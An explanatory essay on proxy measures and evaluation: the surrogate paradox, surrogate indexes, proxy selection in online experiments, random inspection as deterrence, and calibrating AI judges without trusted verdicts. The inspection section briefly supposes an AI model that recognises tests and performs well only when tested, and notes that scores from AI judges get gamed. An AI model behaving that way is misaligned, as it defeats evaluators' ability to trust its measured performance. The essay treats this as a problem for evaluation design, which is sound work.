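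A correlation between a proxy and the outcome is not enough to show that improving the proxy will improve the outcome. The heart drug Tambocor suppressed irregular heartbeats, but *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that it caused over 50,000 deaths. The paper also reproduces a hypothetical example in which such a drug does harm even though it acts only through the heartbeat. The table applies the example's probabilities to 1,000 patients.

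| Patients | Normal rhythm without drug | Normal rhythm with drug | Survivors without drug | Survivors with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 fragile | 294 | 237 | 288 | 232 |
| 700 robust | 14 | 693 | 686 | 693 |
| All 1,000 | 308 | 930 | 974 | 925 |

A normal rhythm raises the survival rate from 0% to 98% among fragile patients and from 98% to 99% among robust ones. The drug triples the number of patients with a normal rhythm, yet 49 more people die. Most of the patients it helps are robust and gain little from a normal rhythm, while it disturbs the rhythm of some fragile patients, who can't survive that. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the proxy and the proxy improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

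Checking Prentice's criterion would have exposed the problem, because among patients with an irregular rhythm, 97% survive without the drug and 10% with it. But researchers can't check this until they know who survived on the drug, and they were using the surrogate to avoid that wait.

Yin and colleagues therefore propose a test that uses survival data only from untreated patients in an earlier study. The simplest version requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the proxy. It rules out the paradox if the proxy's average effect on the outcome exceeds a threshold calculated from the earlier study and the new trial's proxy results. In the example, a normal rhythm raises survival by 30 points on average, which is below the threshold of 37, so the test correctly does not rule out the paradox.

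Comparing average scores can mislead even when Prentice's criterion holds. Suppose survival depends only on a health score, and is 20% at a score of 10, 80% at 50 and 90% at 100. Everyone starts at 50. A treatment moves half of them to 10 and half to 100, which raises the average score to 55 but lowers survival from 80% to 55%. Converting each person's score to a survival rate before averaging would have revealed the harm.

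### The surrogate index

A change may affect the outcome in several ways, and one proxy is unlikely to capture them all. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. Analysts fit the index on older data that include both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, then apply it to the short-term results of a new experiment.

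For example, a software company might find in its records that

predicted renewal rate (%) = 40 + 5 × days of use per week − 10 × complaints per customer

If a redesign adds one day of use and 0.2 complaints, the index predicts that renewals will rise by 5 − 2 = 3 points.

Besides a properly randomised experiment, this prediction relies on two main assumptions. The first is that the redesign affects renewals only through use and complaints, which is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of measures. The second is that the relationship between those measures and renewals in the old records still holds in the new experiment. Both would fail if the redesign raised use by sending constant reminders, since customers would then open the software to stop the reminders rather than because they found it useful. Adding more measures makes the first assumption more plausible, but not the second.

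### How online firms choose proxies

Large online companies can check proxies against their past experiments. In an A/B test, they show a change to a random group of customers and compare that group with a control group. After hundreds of tests, they can see which quick measures, such as clicks, moved in the same direction as the target, such as long-run profit.

The weak point of such a check is the target, which can be noisier than the proxies compared with it. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando, typically with over two million customers in each group. He compared 69 candidate proxies with a target based on profit during the experiment and the following four weeks. The target's reliability was 0.104, the lowest of all the measures, while the median for the candidates was 0.759. About 90% of the variation in the measured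 effects on the target was therefore due to chance. The 0.104 estimate is itself uncertain, and its interval includes zero.

With reliabilities like these, even a perfect proxy would show a correlation of only √(0.104 × 0.759), or 0.28, with the target across experiments. This assumes that the chance errors in the two measures are unrelated, but they are usually related. If one group has more keen shoppers by chance, its clicks and profits will both be higher, whether or not the change had any effect. Analysts at Netflix, Google and Booking have developed ways to remove this shared error.

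Provenzano found that removing the shared error made the ranking of proxies worse. In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method put two proxies in the right order 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. A mild correction that left the shared error in place did best, at 85%.

He explains this by noting that the shared error is largest for measures that are closely related among customers, and at Zalando these also tended to be the better proxies. Suppose the true link between proxy and target is 1.0 for candidate A and 0.8 for B, and shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B. The observed figures are then 2.0 and 1.2, so A leads by 0.8. Subtracting the shared error correctly cuts the lead to 0.2 but leaves the noise from having few experiments. The company would then need 16 times as many experiments to be as sure as before that A is better.

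This result may not hold elsewhere. At another company, misleading headlines might raise clicks and reduce purchases, even though customers who click a lot also buy a lot. Shared sampling error would then make the wrong proxy look better. Provenzano suggests that each company check its own data by splitting the customers in every experiment in half and comparing the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the target in the other. The halves share no sampling error because they contain different people.

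Companies that can measure both the proxy and the target can combine them. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) gives a method for averaging their estimated effects. The proxy gets more weight when its true effects track the target's closely, and less weight as the experiment grows and the target becomes easier to measure.

At Netflix, he applied it to 15 experiments in which the proxy was clicks and the target was plays. With fewer than about 2 million users in each group, the best blend used clicks alone. The weight on clicks fell to 52% with 5 million users and to about 10% with 25 million. These weights depend on the units of each measure, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures.

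His simulations also show a danger in relying on the proxy alone. Unless proxy and target were perfectly aligned, a change that had no effect on the target was more likely to be approved in a larger experiment, because more data made it easier to detect an effect on the proxy.

### Random inspection

Trusted judgements can also change how people work, if anyone's work might be inspected. Suppose a worker gains 10 by cutting corners on a job and loses 100 if caught. If the employer inspects a share p of jobs at random, the expected loss from cutting corners is 100p, which exceeds the gain when p is greater than 0.1. Inspecting more than one job in ten is therefore enough to deter it.

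This assumes that an inspection always reveals poor work and never condemns good work. If it catches a share d of bad jobs and wrongly condemns a share f of good ones, then

inspection rate needed > saving / (penalty × (d − f))

An inspector who rejects half the bad jobs and a tenth of the good ones would have to inspect more than 10 / (100 × 0.4), or a quarter, of all jobs. If the inspector rejects good jobs as often as bad ones (d = f), no amount of inspection works, because careful work is as likely to be rejected as careless work.

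The term d − f is Youden's J again. The judge model in the opening example has a J of 0.5, so it would have to inspect more than a fifth of the work. Running it on everything would be affordable, but people would soon learn which features raise its scores, and J would fall. Experts are harder to fool, but they would also miss a fault that nobody could see for years.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the inspection rate. If the employer can at most withhold a payment of 20, they need to inspect more than half of all jobs. Workers also must not know which jobs the employer will check. If the employer always checks every tenth job, workers can do that one carefully and rush the other nine. Similarly, an AI model that can recognise a test can perform well only when it is being tested.

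The same inspections can also provide the random sample of expert verdicts used to correct a proxy grader. The 200 expert verdicts in the opening example cover 9% of the 2,200 outputs, slightly less than the share needed to deter corner-cutting in the simplest case.

### When no trusted judgement exists

If nobody can give a trusted verdict when the work is done, evaluators can keep the proxy scores and compare them with what happens later. A hospital can check whether the hip replacements that its reviewers rated highly lasted longer than those they rated lower, and a research funder can check whether the findings that its reviewers praised held up when others repeated the experiments.

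Delayed outcomes are useful because they don't depend on the original reviewers' opinions. But by the time they arrive, the surgeons or AI models may have changed, and people may have learned to raise the proxy. Some faults, such as removing a healthy appendix, also never show up in the outcome.

The pattern of disagreements among independent raters can show how reliable each one is, even when no correct answers are known. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces this idea to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. Suppose three judges give pass/fail verdicts, and A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. If their errors are independent, each judge is as likely to misjudge good work as bad, and all do better than chance, then the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C.

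Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose all three judges are detecting whether an answer sounds confident, not whether it is good. They could agree at exactly the same rates, and the method would still estimate A's accuracy at 90%, but that would be its accuracy at detecting confidence. If only 60% of confident answers are good and only 60% of hesitant ones are bad, A's verdicts on quality are right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. Afrin and Shihab's proof that judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error applies here too. Methods that allow for correlated judges must make assumptions about the form of the correlation.

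Delayed outcomes can also share the bias. If reviewers and later readers both admire polished prose, highly rated papers will collect more citations, which will seem to confirm the reviewers' judgement. Measures that work in different ways are more convincing. For instance, the result of an attempt to repeat an experiment doesn't depend on how well the paper was written.

Evaluators can also test a judge for particular weaknesses without knowing the quality of any output, for instance by changing only an answer's formatting. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how much such changes move a judge's scores. They then shrink the scores and add random noise so that differences the bias could have caused no longer look meaningful. The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The method's guarantee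 covers unknown biases only if their effects are no larger than those of the measured ones, and the adjusted scores could still be wrong for other reasons.

Evaluators can also plant faults, for example by replacing a source in a report with one that doesn't support the claim. They then know the right verdict on that point and can count how often the judge finds the fault. A judge that misses most of the planted citations is unfit to check sources, but one that catches them all may still miss other kinds of error.
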